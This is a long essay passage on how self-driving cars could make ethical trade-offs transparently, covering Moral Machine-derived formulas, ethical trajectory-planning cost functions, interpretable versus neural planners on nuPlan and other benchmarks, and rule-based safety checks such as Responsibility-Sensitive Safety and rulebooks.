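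The Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should kill, has collected roughly 40 million judgements, enough to test finer distinctions. The visitors did not use virtual reality, but *How does the method change what we measure?* found that people make largely the same choices in virtual reality as in text.

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used 15,226,477 of these judgements, all about an empty car that must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They wanted a readable formula that predicted the answers as well as a neural network did. Their method has five steps:

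1. Fit a readable formula. Theirs added up a value for each person or animal in a group, then subtracted penalties if the group was crossing illegally or if the car had to swerve to save it.
2. Train a neural network on the same judgements.
3. List the dilemmas where the formula and the network disagree most.
4. Look for what those dilemmas have in common, and add it to the formula as a named principle.
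5. Fit the formula again, and repeat until it predicts about as well as the network.

The third step is unusual because it compares the formula with the network's predictions, while researchers normally compare a formula with the data. In one dilemma, the car was heading for four people, with a dog and three cats on the other side, and 99.4 per cent of 649 answers were to kill the people. In 44 similar dilemmas, the figure was between 11 and 26 per cent. The 99.4 per cent was probably an error in the data, but it was the formula's largest miss, and researchers could have wasted a lot of time trying to explain it. The network had learned from all the dilemmas together and predicted 17 per cent, close to the formula's 12 per cent, so this case was no longer on the list of large misses.

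The remaining disagreements were more useful. When a person was crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal was crossing legally in the other lane, most people swerved to save the person. The formula often predicted the opposite, because its two penalties together outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added the principle that humans come before animals. In the same round they added principles about age, sex, fitness, status and the number of victims. They added pregnancy and doctors in the second round, and in the last two rounds they combined the principles with the crossing signal and the need to swerve.

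| Model | Judgements predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Penalties only | 63.0% |
| Values only | 71.9% |
| Values and penalties (the starting formula) | 75.6% |
| After one round of improvement | 76.0% |
| After four rounds | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The final formula matched the network's accuracy, though the network did slightly better on another measure. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that readable models need not be less accurate if their inputs are well structured. That condition matters because the study gave even the network a list such as "one girl, two dogs" rather than a picture.

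The four rounds improved a formula with 22 numbers by only 1.2 percentage points, and the resulting formula has about 200 numbers. The longer formula is also easy to misread. Its principle about humans and animals has a weight of 1.034 but is listed further down, so a reader who sees only the values for a man (0.339) and a dog (0.333) could wrongly conclude that people hardly distinguish them. Someone who wanted a formula that the public could discuss might reasonably stop at 22 numbers and accept the small loss.

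### Principles from ethicists' verdicts

GenEth, a program that Anderson and Anderson presented in 2014, learns from ethicists instead of a crowd. According to *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018), ethicists score how far each of two possible actions satisfies or violates certain duties, and say which action is preferable. The program then searches for a principle consistent with all their verdicts. The principle consists of minimum differences between the two actions' scores.

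Anderson and Anderson's driving example concerns when a car should take control from its driver. The following two cases of this kind are simplified, with invented scores. In the first, a driver drifts towards a cyclist without reacting. Taking over would improve the score for preventing harm by 4 points, and the ethicists say the car should do so. In the second, a driver crosses a lane marking to avoid a puddle on an empty road. Taking over would improve that score by only 1 point and would override the driver's choice, so the ethicists say the car should leave her in control.

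The program starts with the lowest possible threshold for harm and raises it only until the principle gives the right answer about the puddle. The resulting principle is "take over if this prevents at least 2 points of harm". If a new case scores 3, the car takes over, although no ethicist has considered such a case. Thresholds of 3 and 4 would also have fitted the two verdicts, so an ethicist who disagrees with taking over can add the new case and have the program learn the principle again.

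According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), GenEth can explain a choice by stating how the options compared on each duty and citing the principle. This explanation is faithful because the program uses the principle to choose. But GenEth learns only from cases where the ethicists agree on the duties, the scores and the verdict. They would probably find it much harder to agree on how much risk a cyclist should bear to protect a passenger.

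### A planner with its ethics written down

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that uses a written ethical formula to choose every trajectory, in ordinary traffic as well as in emergencies. Like Goodall's severity formula, this formula multiplies the probability of a collision by the harm, but it also accounts for how the risk is divided.

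The planner generates many candidate trajectories and estimates the risk to each road user for each one. Harm is scored from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a standing 75-kilogram pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the formula gives a speed change of 9.5 metres per second for the pedestrian and 0.5 for the car. A planner that minimised only the risk to its own car would therefore give little weight to avoiding her. By design, the harm estimate excludes age, gender and property damage.

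The planner then rules out trajectories above a maximum acceptable risk, as long as a safer one exists. For example, it will stay behind a cyclist if overtaking is too dangerous. Among the remaining trajectories it chooses the one with the lowest total cost for risk, comfort and travel time. If no trajectory is acceptable, it ignores comfort and time. The cost of risk is

$$J_{\text{Risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

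where each *w* is a weight and the terms are:

- *J_B*, the average risk to everyone in the scene.
- *J_E*, the average difference in risk between two people, which makes unequal risks more costly.
- *J_M*, the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is, with an exponent that can reduce its influence.
- *J_R*, a discount for people who are responsible for the danger, such as someone who breaks a traffic rule. Their risk counts for less, but it always counts for something.

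Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner through 2,000 simulated scenes with equal weights and compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the car's own risk was similar with both planners, but the risks to other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were significantly lower with the ethical one. Pedestrians and cyclists still bore more risk than the car, because a collision hurts them more.

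The simulated crashes were less conclusive. The two planners caused similar total harm to road users outside the car, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to the small number of crashes and to errors in the risk estimates. The other simulated road users also never reacted to the car, so the test left out the responsibility term. The formula moved estimated risk in the intended direction, but the study is weak evidence that it would prevent injuries on real streets.

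### Two trajectories and three pedestrians

A smaller formula shows what an injured person could do with one. Suppose a car has two possible trajectories, which give three pedestrians these chances of serious injury:

| Trajectory | First pedestrian | Second | Third | Total risk | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

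B has the lower total, but A is better for whoever is worst off. Let the planner give weight *w* to the highest risk and 1 − *w* to the total:

$$\text{cost}(A) = 0.02w + 0.06(1-w) = 0.06 - 0.04w$$

$$\text{cost}(B) = 0.05w + 0.05(1-w) = 0.05$$

The costs are equal when *w* is 0.25. Below that the car takes B, and above it the car takes A.

Suppose the maker has set *w* at 0.4. The formula gives 0.044 for A and 0.05 for B, so the car takes A, the lower, and injures the third pedestrian, who would have been safe under B. If she asks why, the maker can give her two exact counterfactual explanations. The car would have taken B if the first pedestrian's risk under B had been below 0.044, or if *w* had been below 0.25. Anyone can check both explanations by hand. They also help predict what the car will do next time, because it applies the same formula in every scene.

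She can then dispute the value of *w* without knowing anything about neural networks. In 1,000 such situations, A would injure about 60 people and B about 50, so choosing any *w* above 0.25 means accepting about ten more injuries to avoid concentrating the risk on one person. If that person were a random passer-by each time, everyone would be safer under B, which is a good argument for a low *w*. If that person were nearly always a cyclist, B would make cyclists bear the risk for everybody else, and they could reasonably demand a higher *w*.

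A written formula also lets outsiders find mistakes that its designers missed. Suppose Geisslinger and colleagues' formula is used with equal weights, and two pedestrians would suffer the same harm if the car hit them. If one has a risk of 0.05 and the other has none, the average risk is 0.025 and the difference is 0.05, for a total of 0.075. If both have a risk of 0.05, the average is 0.05 and the difference is zero, so the total is only 0.05. The greatest possible harm is the same in both cases and the responsibility term is zero. Since a lower total counts as better, the formula ranks endangering both pedestrians above endangering one, although the added risk helps nobody.

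Philosophers call this problem levelling down, a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake. In this example, the problem disappears if the equality term gets less than half the weight of the average risk. A network trained to produce equal risks might have the same fault, but an auditor would have to find it by testing the network on different scenes.

### When the public's judgement is a bad guide

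A formula that predicts people's judgements perfectly could still be wrong about whom a car should protect. In the Moral Machine data that Agrawal and colleagues used, people choosing between a criminal and a dog saved the criminal only 37 to 56 per cent of the time, depending on the lane and the crossing signal. In their follow-up experiment the figure was 63 to 78 per cent, still well below the figure for other human characters. Their final formula gives a criminal a lower value than a dog and has separate weights for age, sex and body size. A car that followed it would break the German rule against distinguishing people by personal features.

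This is a strong objection to copying public opinion, but it also shows an advantage of a readable formula. Anyone can find the weight for criminals and demand its removal. The network presumably learned the same prejudice, but nobody can simply delete it because it is spread over more than 3,000 weights.

Some of the public's judgements may deserve a place in the formula. Agrawal and colleagues found that people blame children less than adults for crossing illegally. In most comparisons in their follow-up experiment, people were more lenient towards a child crossing illegally when no adult was in the group. Geisslinger and colleagues' responsibility term ignores age, so it would apply the same discount to a seven-year-old who runs into the road as to an adult. Making an exception for children would require the planner to consider age, which its designers excluded to avoid discrimination.

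Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, object that the Moral Machine records people's choices without their reasons. People may spare a child because she can't get out of the way or because she has lived fewer years. Only the first reason would also protect a disabled adult, so a designer needs to know which one people had in mind.

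Their alternative is augmented utilitarianism, a framework that considers the action and the agent as well as the harm to the person at risk. It leaves the values blank for society to fill in. The result is an ethical goal function, which scores each option:

$$U(x) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(A_i(x))$$

Here *x* is the state of the world, *A_i* is an attribute such as physical harm or legality, *u_i* turns it into a score, and *w_i* is its weight.

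To find the attributes, Gros and colleagues gave descriptions of traffic scenes to 100 people aged 18 to 34. Some scenes were life-or-death situations and others were ordinary driving. The participants rated each attribute's relevance from 1 to 5, explained their answers and could propose other attributes.

| Attribute | Life-or-death scenes | Ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
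| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Legality of the car's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Avoiding damage to the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Social status | 1.86 | 1.63 |

Social status came last, although the Moral Machine had found that it influenced people's choices. Gros and colleagues suggest the results may differ because their participants, mostly students, were more progressive, and because the Moral Machine forces visitors to choose between two outcomes. Participants also proposed adding environmental harm and energy efficiency.

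Gros and colleagues infer that the weights may need to change when a situation becomes critical, but fixed weights could explain the participants' ratings more simply. Suppose a serious injury always counts 1,000 times as much as a scratch on the car. If a manoeuvre would certainly scratch the car but avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of injury, the scratch matters more. If it would avoid a one-in-ten chance, the risk of injury matters 100 times more than the scratch. Fixed weights would also remove the need to define when a situation becomes critical.

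The ratings can't serve as weights. A score of 4.61 for physical harm and 2.42 for legality doesn't mean people would break two traffic laws to prevent one injury. Gros and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet turned their findings into an algorithm for driving.

### Uncertain injuries

Dilemmas in which someone is sure to be hit can't show how much risk people would accept. Sütfeld and colleagues ask what a car should do if it can either kill a dog almost certainly or take a 5 per cent risk of injuring a human. They suggest extending their model to include probabilities. This would improve it, but multiplying the values they found by probabilities wouldn't be enough, because those values reflect how consistently people chose. If 99 per cent of drivers would hit a dog to spare a human, we know that they agree, but not whether they would accept a 5 per cent risk to the human to save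 the dog.

New experiments could ask participants directly to choose between trajectories such as A and B, with the risks shown as numbers or as many simulated outcomes. If people switched from B to A when the first pedestrian's risk under B rose above 0.044, their choices would imply a *w* of 0.4. Small probabilities would be harder to study, because few people have a clear opinion about the difference between one in a million and one in ten million.

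### Who sets the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights to a social consensus and do not claim that equal weights are right. They plan to study what users prefer, and they consider it important to let users choose. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) rejects a related proposal, an "ethical knob" that would let passengers choose between protecting themselves, protecting others and treating everyone equally. A passenger who picked the selfish setting might cause the death of a pedestrian who would otherwise have lived. This seems a decisive objection to letting a passenger alone set *w*, since the pedestrian would have no say.

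Reed and colleagues would not leave the choice to manufacturers either, because different brands might then treat the same pedestrian differently. They want legislators to set the ethical goal function after consulting the public, as legislators already do with traffic rules. Developers told them that clear guidance would be welcome.

Existing traffic law covers too little of the ethical judgement to serve as the model. Reed and colleagues examined responses to a British consultation on whether automated cars should ever exceed the speed limit or mount the pavement. Some respondents said never, while others would allow a car to speed up to finish overtaking, or to mount the kerb at low speed to let an ambulance pass. Drivers use their discretion in such cases, but software needs a way to compare the danger on the pavement with the delay to the ambulance.

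A legislature could publish that comparison and change it later, but it would still have to choose a number on which people disagree. Even the most common answer to each Moral Machine dilemma matches only about 80 per cent of individual judgements, and many of those dilemmas are easy. A vote would at least give the people who bear the risk a way to influence the number, though it would not make the number morally correct.

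### Where the risk numbers come from

The formula can be clear even when its inputs are hard to explain. Geisslinger and colleagues use a neural network to predict where other road users will go, and the collision probabilities depend on its predictions. Suppose that in the example with three pedestrians, an error in these predictions puts the first pedestrian's risk under B at 0.04 instead of 0.05. With *w* still at 0.4, B's cost is now 0.04 and A's is still 0.044, so the car takes B. The company can explain that B had the lower cost, but it may not be able to explain why the network's predictions understated the pedestrian's risk.

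The formula still makes the remaining problem easier because it separates the moral question of how much risk to impose on a pedestrian from the factual question of where she will walk. Engineers can check the network's predictions against what happened. The network predicts a range of likely positions, so when it gives a 90 per cent probability that a pedestrian will be inside a certain area, she should be there about 90 times in 100. Engineers should run this check separately for children, because good predictions for adults could hide bad ones for children.

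Another difficulty is that other road users may face different risks from the ones the car calculates. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) argues that planners consider risk only from the car's perspective. For example, a cyclist may swerve if the car comes up fast behind her, because she doesn't know it plans to slow down. The paper's planner can switch between road users' perspectives, and it drives more cautiously when others would find its actions hard to predict. Geisslinger and colleagues' formula could use risk estimates from these perspectives without changing its weights.

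Developers could also use the written formula only for training. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) includes average risk, equality and the worst-off person in the penalty that a learning system tries to reduce. Anyone can read the formula to see what the developers wanted, but a system trained this way may not have learned to follow it in every situation. The published weights would therefore explain a particular swerve only if the car used them to choose it.

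## Can a transparent planner drive as well as a neural one?

A short formula can determine how a car divides risk, but the car also has to merge, overtake and follow traffic. If a transparent planner did all this as well as a neural network, developers would have little reason to use an opaque one. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that decisions that can seriously affect someone's life should be made with models people can understand directly, rather than opaque ones explained afterwards.

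Cynthia Rudin points out that a post-hoc explanation can't match an opaque model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. She also denies that opaque models are generally more accurate. American courts use COMPAS, a secret formula with more than 130 factors, to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS.

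Rudin suggests a law that would ban deploying an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a transparent one performed as well. A weaker version would only require companies to report how well transparent models perform on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2021 survey, gives a stricter version of the first proposal, which would require the company to prove that no comparable transparent model exists.

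### Many good models, and perhaps a simple one

Rudin's technical argument starts from the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. If *L(f)* is the error of model *f* on the data and *f̂* is the best model available, the good models are those with

$$L(f) \leq L(\hat{f}) + \theta$$

where θ is a small tolerance, such as one percentage point. Statisticians call this collection the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives assumptions under which researchers can prove that such a model exists before anyone has found it.

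Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain why large sets of about equally good models are common. Two defendants with identical records may behave differently, so no model can predict every arrest. On 1,000 test cases, chance typically moves a model's measured error by 0.4 percentage points if its true error is 2 per cent, but by 1.4 points if it is 30 per cent. Complex models also fit random quirks in noisy training data and then do worse on new cases. When analysts notice this, they switch to simpler models, and a larger fraction of those are about equally good.

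Finding people in camera images doesn't meet these conditions. Rudin (2025) acknowledges in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that image labels have little noise, because a picture of a chair is always a picture of a chair, and that complex networks dominate the field. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) also applies the argument mainly to noisy tables of data. For images, Rudin's earlier paper presents a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs. It was about as accurate as the network it came from, and it displays the matches it used. But it still computes similarity from learned numbers, so it is much less transparent than three rules.

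A planner that receives a list of objects comes closer. Its inputs have meanings, and the human driving it learns from is noisy, since one driver passes a cyclist at 1 metre and another at 1.6. However, Semenova and colleagues assume independent cases with yes-or-no labels, whereas each of a planner's actions changes the situation it faces next. A slight steering error, repeated ten times a second, can take the car to a position that appears in none of the recordings it learned from. Two models that predict human drivers' actions equally well may therefore drive very differently.

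There is some evidence that many different models can do well at driving tasks. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) cites a study in which models that predicted driving actions about equally well gave significantly different explanations for the same predictions. Its own experiments found networks that behaved identically in a simulated task but relied on their inputs to different degrees. After a software update, then, an old explanation may no longer be true even if the car drives exactly as before. These findings don't show that a simple model is among the good ones.

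### The planner that won in 2023

Since the theory doesn't settle the matter for driving, researchers have to build transparent planners and test them. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built one called PDM-Closed. It repeats these steps as it drives:

1. Search the map for the lanes along the route and take their centreline.
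2. Predict that every other road user will keep the same speed and direction.
3. Generate 15 trajectories, using five target speeds from 20 to 100 per cent of the limit, each on the centreline, a metre to its left and a metre to its right.
4. Simulate the car following each trajectory for four seconds.
5. Score each one for safety, traffic rules, progress and comfort, and choose the highest score.
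6. Brake hard if even the chosen trajectory would cause a collision within two seconds.

The speed along each trajectory comes from the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula more than twenty years old:

$$\text{acceleration} = a\,\bigl[\,1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (s^*/s)^{2}\,\bigr]$$

Here *v* is the car's speed, *v₀* its target speed, *s* the gap to the vehicle ahead, *s\** the desired safety margin, *a* the car's maximum acceleration and δ an exponent that engineers choose. Suppose *a* is 1 metre per second squared, δ is 4, *s\** is 20 metres, and the car is travelling at 12 metres per second with a target of 15. With a gap of 40 metres, the formula gives 1 − 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.34, so the car speeds up. With a gap of 20 metres, it gives −0.41, so the car slows down.

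Dauner and colleagues tested the planner on nuPlan, a simulator that builds 15-second scenes from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. It scores the driving in each scene from 0 to 100 for progress, comfort, obeying the speed limit and time to collision. Most serious failures, such as an at-fault collision, reduce the score to zero. Other vehicles either replay their recorded movements or react to the car. On Val14, a set of 1,118 scenes, PDM-Closed scored 93 with replayed traffic and 92 with reactive traffic. The best learned planner they tested scored 73 and 72, lower than the old speed formula on its own (76 and 77).

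A version of PDM-Closed then came first among 25 teams in the 2023 nuPlan challenge. It included a neural network, but the network adjusted only the part of the trajectory more than two seconds ahead. The simulator's controller ignored that part, so the rules alone determined how the car drove.

Doing well in the challenge required the network because the scoring also rewarded predicting what the recorded driver did. A small network that received no information about other road users predicted best, scoring 86 out of 100, but it scored only 50 when it had to drive in replayed traffic. PDM-Closed scored 42 for prediction. A developer who judged planners by how well they matched recordings would have chosen the small network, even though it couldn't detect pedestrians.

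### What learned planners have scored since

Learned planners have mostly closed the gap. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) and *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) collect recent results. Each pair in the table gives the score with replayed traffic, then with reactive traffic. Test14-hard is a set of scenes that researchers chose because PDM-Closed performed poorly on them.

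| Planner | Type | Val14 | Test14-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 / 92.1 | 65.1 / 75.2 |
| Look's best rule-based planner on nuPlan | Rules | 90.0 / 90.4 | 75.3 / 79.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 89.9 / 82.8 | 76.0 / 69.2 |
| CaRL | Learned | 91.3 / 90.6 | not given |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned | not given / 93.8 | not given |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Learned and rules | 94.3 / 92.9 | 78.9 / 82.0 |
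| Mosaic | Learned and rules | 95.6 / 94.2 | not given |

With reactive traffic, GIGAFLOW, which learned entirely by driving among copies of itself in simulation, scores higher than PDM-Closed. CaRL, which also used reinforcement learning, and *MDG* (2025), another learned planner, score slightly lower than PDM-Closed. Adding rules to the Diffusion Planner raised its reactive score on Val14 by about 10 points.

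Some of the advantage of rules comes from the test. PDM-Closed chooses trajectories with a scoring function that closely resembles nuPlan's own. Look's planners use their own scoring functions and still reach 90, so this similarity can't explain the whole result. The simulated traffic also helps, because the reacting vehicles follow the same speed formula as PDM-Closed. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced these vehicles with more realistic ones and found that the benefit to rule-based planners did not carry over.

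Unusual scenes are much harder for all planners. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) introduced interPlan, which adds roadworks, crashed cars and jaywalkers to nuPlan scenes. PDM-Closed was the best planner in the study but scored only 42. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) gave it perfect knowledge of how others would move, and its score rose only to 47. Its 15 trajectories all stay within a metre of the centreline, so it can't drive around a wreck, however well it predicts the traffic.

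### Replacing the planner in an end-to-end model

nuPlan gives every planner a detailed map and the true position of every road user, which no car on the road has. Look's study is the better test for cars that rely on cameras. It used UniAD, an end-to-end model that, unlike many, also outputs objects, forecasts and road areas. Look froze everything except the planner, then replaced that with sixteen planners from robotics textbooks in turn. They drove in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images, inserts extra cars and scores driving from 0 to 100.

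Nine of the sixteen planners did better than UniAD's own planner and seven did worse. The best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8. It searched for a drivable path around stationary objects, then optimised steering and speed against the forecast positions of moving ones. In 80 scenes with a stationary car, it hit that car 13 times, compared with 31 for UniAD's planner. But it did no better than UniAD's planner against cars that steered at it, because UniAD's forecasts didn't include the turn.

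Swapping planners also helps diagnose crashes. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the best textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so the fault lay in UniAD's planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and Look can't establish whether perception or planning was to blame. After a real crash, a company could use this method to help determine whether its network failed to detect a person or detected her but planned badly, as long as its perception produces readable output.

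UniAD dates from 2023, and newer learned models do better. One scored 44.9 on the same HUGSIM scenes. Others reportedly scored up to 54.7, but on different versions of the simulator, so the scores may not be comparable. On NAVSIM, a test where the traffic doesn't react, *PlanWAM* (2026) reports 90.9 for its learned planner and 90.3 for the human driver. So transparent planners can beat some neural planners from camera data, but not the best. Rudin's weaker proposal would suit this situation, since a company could run a textbook planner on the output of its own perception system and publish the results alongside those of its neural planner.

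### Who bears the risk in a benchmark

None of these scores measures how a planner divides risk between people. A planner that passes a cyclist at 0.6 metres can get the same score as one that passes her at 1.5 metres, if neither hits her and both keep up their speed. In one interPlan scene, PDM-Closed avoided pedestrians by swerving around them at high speed, which counts as avoiding a collision. HUGSIM inserts only cars and doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane, so a planner could improve its score by shifting risk to oncoming drivers.

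The scores are also weak evidence of safety on real roads. The 1,118 scenes of Val14 amount to less than five hours of driving, and PDM-Closed caused 25 collisions in them. Many such collisions come from flaws in the simulation, as when a scene begins just before an unavoidable crash. But nobody could tell from so little driving whether a planner would seriously injure someone once in a million miles or once in a hundred million. PDM-Closed also doesn't change lanes, so a company couldn't install it in a robotaxi as it is.

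### Small trees and small networks

Developers can also try to convert a learned planner into a smaller model that people can read. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama turned networks into decision trees. A trained network labels many situations with the action it would take, and a program fits a tree to those labels. The tree then acts by itself, the network labels the new situations the tree reaches, and the program refits the tree. This repetition matters because the tree's mistakes lead to situations the network never encountered. One tree played a version of the video game Pong, but its input was a few numbers, such as the ball's position, rather than the picture.

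Paleja and colleagues applied a related idea to driving in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022). They trained small trees directly by reinforcement learning, with a simple control formula at the end of each branch. In simulated driving tasks, the trees matched or beat networks that had several hundred times as many parameters. As in Pong, the inputs were already readable quantities.

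If such a tree drives the car, its explanations are faithful. A tree with ten levels can have 1,024 endings, but each decision passes through only ten tests, such as "gap below 12 metres", so a large logical model can still give short explanations, as Rudin notes. Someone who wants to know how the car treats cyclists in general would still need a computer to search all the branches. If the network drives and the tree only explains it, the tree is a post-hoc explanation, with the weakness Rudin describes.

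A network can also be small without being readable. In *Neural Circuit Policies Enabling Auditable Autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) kept a car in its lane with a control network of 19 neurons and 253 connections, a design inspired by the nervous system of a worm. An engineer could trace a steering command back through every connection, but only as far as 32 unnamed numbers that a larger image network had computed from the camera picture. To find out which parts of the road mattered, the researchers used heat maps, as they would have for a large network. The task was only to steer along a lane, so we can infer little from the network's small size about a planner that has to choose between a cyclist and an oncoming car.

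### A network proposes and rules decide

The highest Val14 scores in the table belong to planners that combine networks with rules. Mosaic shows how one works. At each step, PDM-Closed proposes one trajectory, and FlowDrive\*, a neural planner with some rules of its own, proposes another. A shared check predicts where everyone will be over the next two seconds and rejects any trajectory that would cause an at-fault collision. A formula then scores what remains:

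$$S = S_{\text{coll}} \cdot S_{\text{area}} \cdot S_{\text{direction}} \cdot G_{\text{progress}} \cdot \frac{2c + 5p + 7t}{14}$$

The first three factors fall below 1 if the trajectory leads to a later at-fault collision, leaves the road or goes against traffic. The fourth penalises standing still. In the fraction, *c* is comfort, *p* is progress and *t* is time to collision, all between 0 and 1. The car follows the trajectory with the higher score. If the check rejects both, the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared.

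Suppose neither trajectory triggers a penalty and both are perfectly comfortable. The network's trajectory has *p* = 0.9 and *t* = 0.8, and the rule-based one has *p* = 0.6 and *t* = 1. The network's trajectory scores 0.864 and the rule-based one 0.857, so the car accepts a shorter time to collision to make faster progress. Anyone can see that the weights of 5 and 7 caused this choice and argue that 7 is too low.

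Readers can also find a worse problem in the collision factor without running a test. The formula treats hitting a person as a minor matter, because the factor is 1 minus the share of the car's own area that would overlap with the object it hits. A pedestrian takes up perhaps 0.25 square metres and the car 10, so driving right over her would lower the score by only 2.5 per cent, while overlapping with a van by half the car's area would lower it by 50 per cent. The two-second check normally rejects the trajectory before the car reaches her, so the flaw affects only predictions further ahead.

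The new safety check reduced collisions, while combining the planners mainly improved the driving in other ways. On Val14, each planner alone, with its original safety check, caused 25 at-fault collisions. Mosaic caused 16, but 40 when Le Large and colleagues switched off the new check. Either planner with the new check caused about as many collisions as Mosaic. On interPlan, Mosaic scored 54.1, compared with 44.1 for FlowDrive\* and 42.7 for PDM-Closed. With jaywalkers, it scored 86, compared with 78 and 54, though there were only ten such scenes.

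### Safe distances and ordered rules

A check needs a definition of "too dangerous". Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed one in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They called it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. For a car following another, the smallest safe gap is

$$d = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{u^2}{2B}$$

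or zero if this is negative. Here *v* is the speed of the car behind and *u* that of the car in front, and ρ is the response time. The formula assumes the worst: the car behind accelerates at *a* until it responds and then brakes at only *b*, while the car in front brakes at *B*.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of half a second, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared. The gap must be at least 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres. If it is shorter, the car must respond by braking at *b* or harder.

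If the engineers set *b* at 6, the required gap shrinks to 22 metres. The car can then follow more closely, but it must brake harder when it has to stop, which endangers a motorcyclist behind it. The formula shows this trade-off but doesn't determine which value is right.

When several rules apply, the software also needs to know which comes first. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method from nuTonomy, which later became part of Motional. Each rule measures how badly a trajectory violates it, and the rulebook ranks the rules. Suppose "don't hit people" comes first, "don't cross the solid line" second and "don't delay" third, and a delivery van blocks the lane. Driving around the van would violate the second rule and waiting would violate the third, so the car waits. If a child ran out and the car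 could avoid her only by crossing the line, it would cross.

### What the rules can explain

When a rule rejects a trajectory, the record can contain a faithful explanation, for example that the car did not overtake because the trajectory would have touched the cyclist after 1.4 seconds. An investigator can repeat the calculation and work out how much farther to the right the cyclist would have had to be for the check to allow the pass.

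The record can't explain why the network proposed overtaking. This matters most when the proposal breaks no rule. Mosaic followed FlowDrive\* in 71 per cent of time steps, mostly because the two planners' scores were equal and Mosaic is designed to favour the learned planner in a tie. If the network passes a cyclist at 0.9 metres and the check allows anything above 0.8, the rules explain only why the pass was permissible. The ethical choice in ordinary traffic is how much room to leave, and the network made that choice when it left 0.9 metres rather than 1.5.

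A company can explain more of a car's choices when its rules rank many proposals than when they only veto one. If the network proposes 50 trajectories and a formula with explicit ethical weights chooses among them, the company can say why the formula selected 1.5 metres. But the formula can't choose a trajectory that the network didn't propose.

Rules also depend on what the car detects. If its software misses a pedestrian, the check will allow a trajectory that hits her. The safety layer in Motional's test stopped the car for a cyclist the planner hadn't accounted for, but only because some part of the car had detected him. A separate sensor for the safety layer would help, as long as it doesn't miss the same people.

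### What the rules cost

Strict rules make a car hesitant. In heavy traffic, other drivers will move into a 40-metre gap, and the car has to drop back each time. False alarms are a more serious problem. Suppose a check runs ten times a second and wrongly orders an emergency stop once in a million checks. One car would brake needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would do so about 1,080 times a day, and the people behind would bear much of the risk. Mosaic's emergency stop doesn't have to pass the collision check, so no rule covers the danger to the people behind.

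Rules also conflict. If staying behind the line always outranks avoiding delay, the car behind the delivery van could wait all afternoon. Reversing the ranking would make it cross the line to save a second. Always putting people's safety first would keep the car parked, since driving always adds some risk. Engineers therefore have to add thresholds, such as ignoring risks below one in a billion, and each threshold is another ethical choice. Waymo's school-bus recall involved a conflict of this kind, between waiting for the bus and getting out of its way.

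Nobody can write a rule for every situation in advance. Gros and colleagues, who favour combining networks with written goals, concede that explicit knowledge is hard to maintain and that written models handle raw sensor data inefficiently. Tesla's Elluswamy goes further and argues that nobody can write good penalties even for a puddle. The interPlan results support him on unusual scenes, but the purely learned planners tested there did no better.

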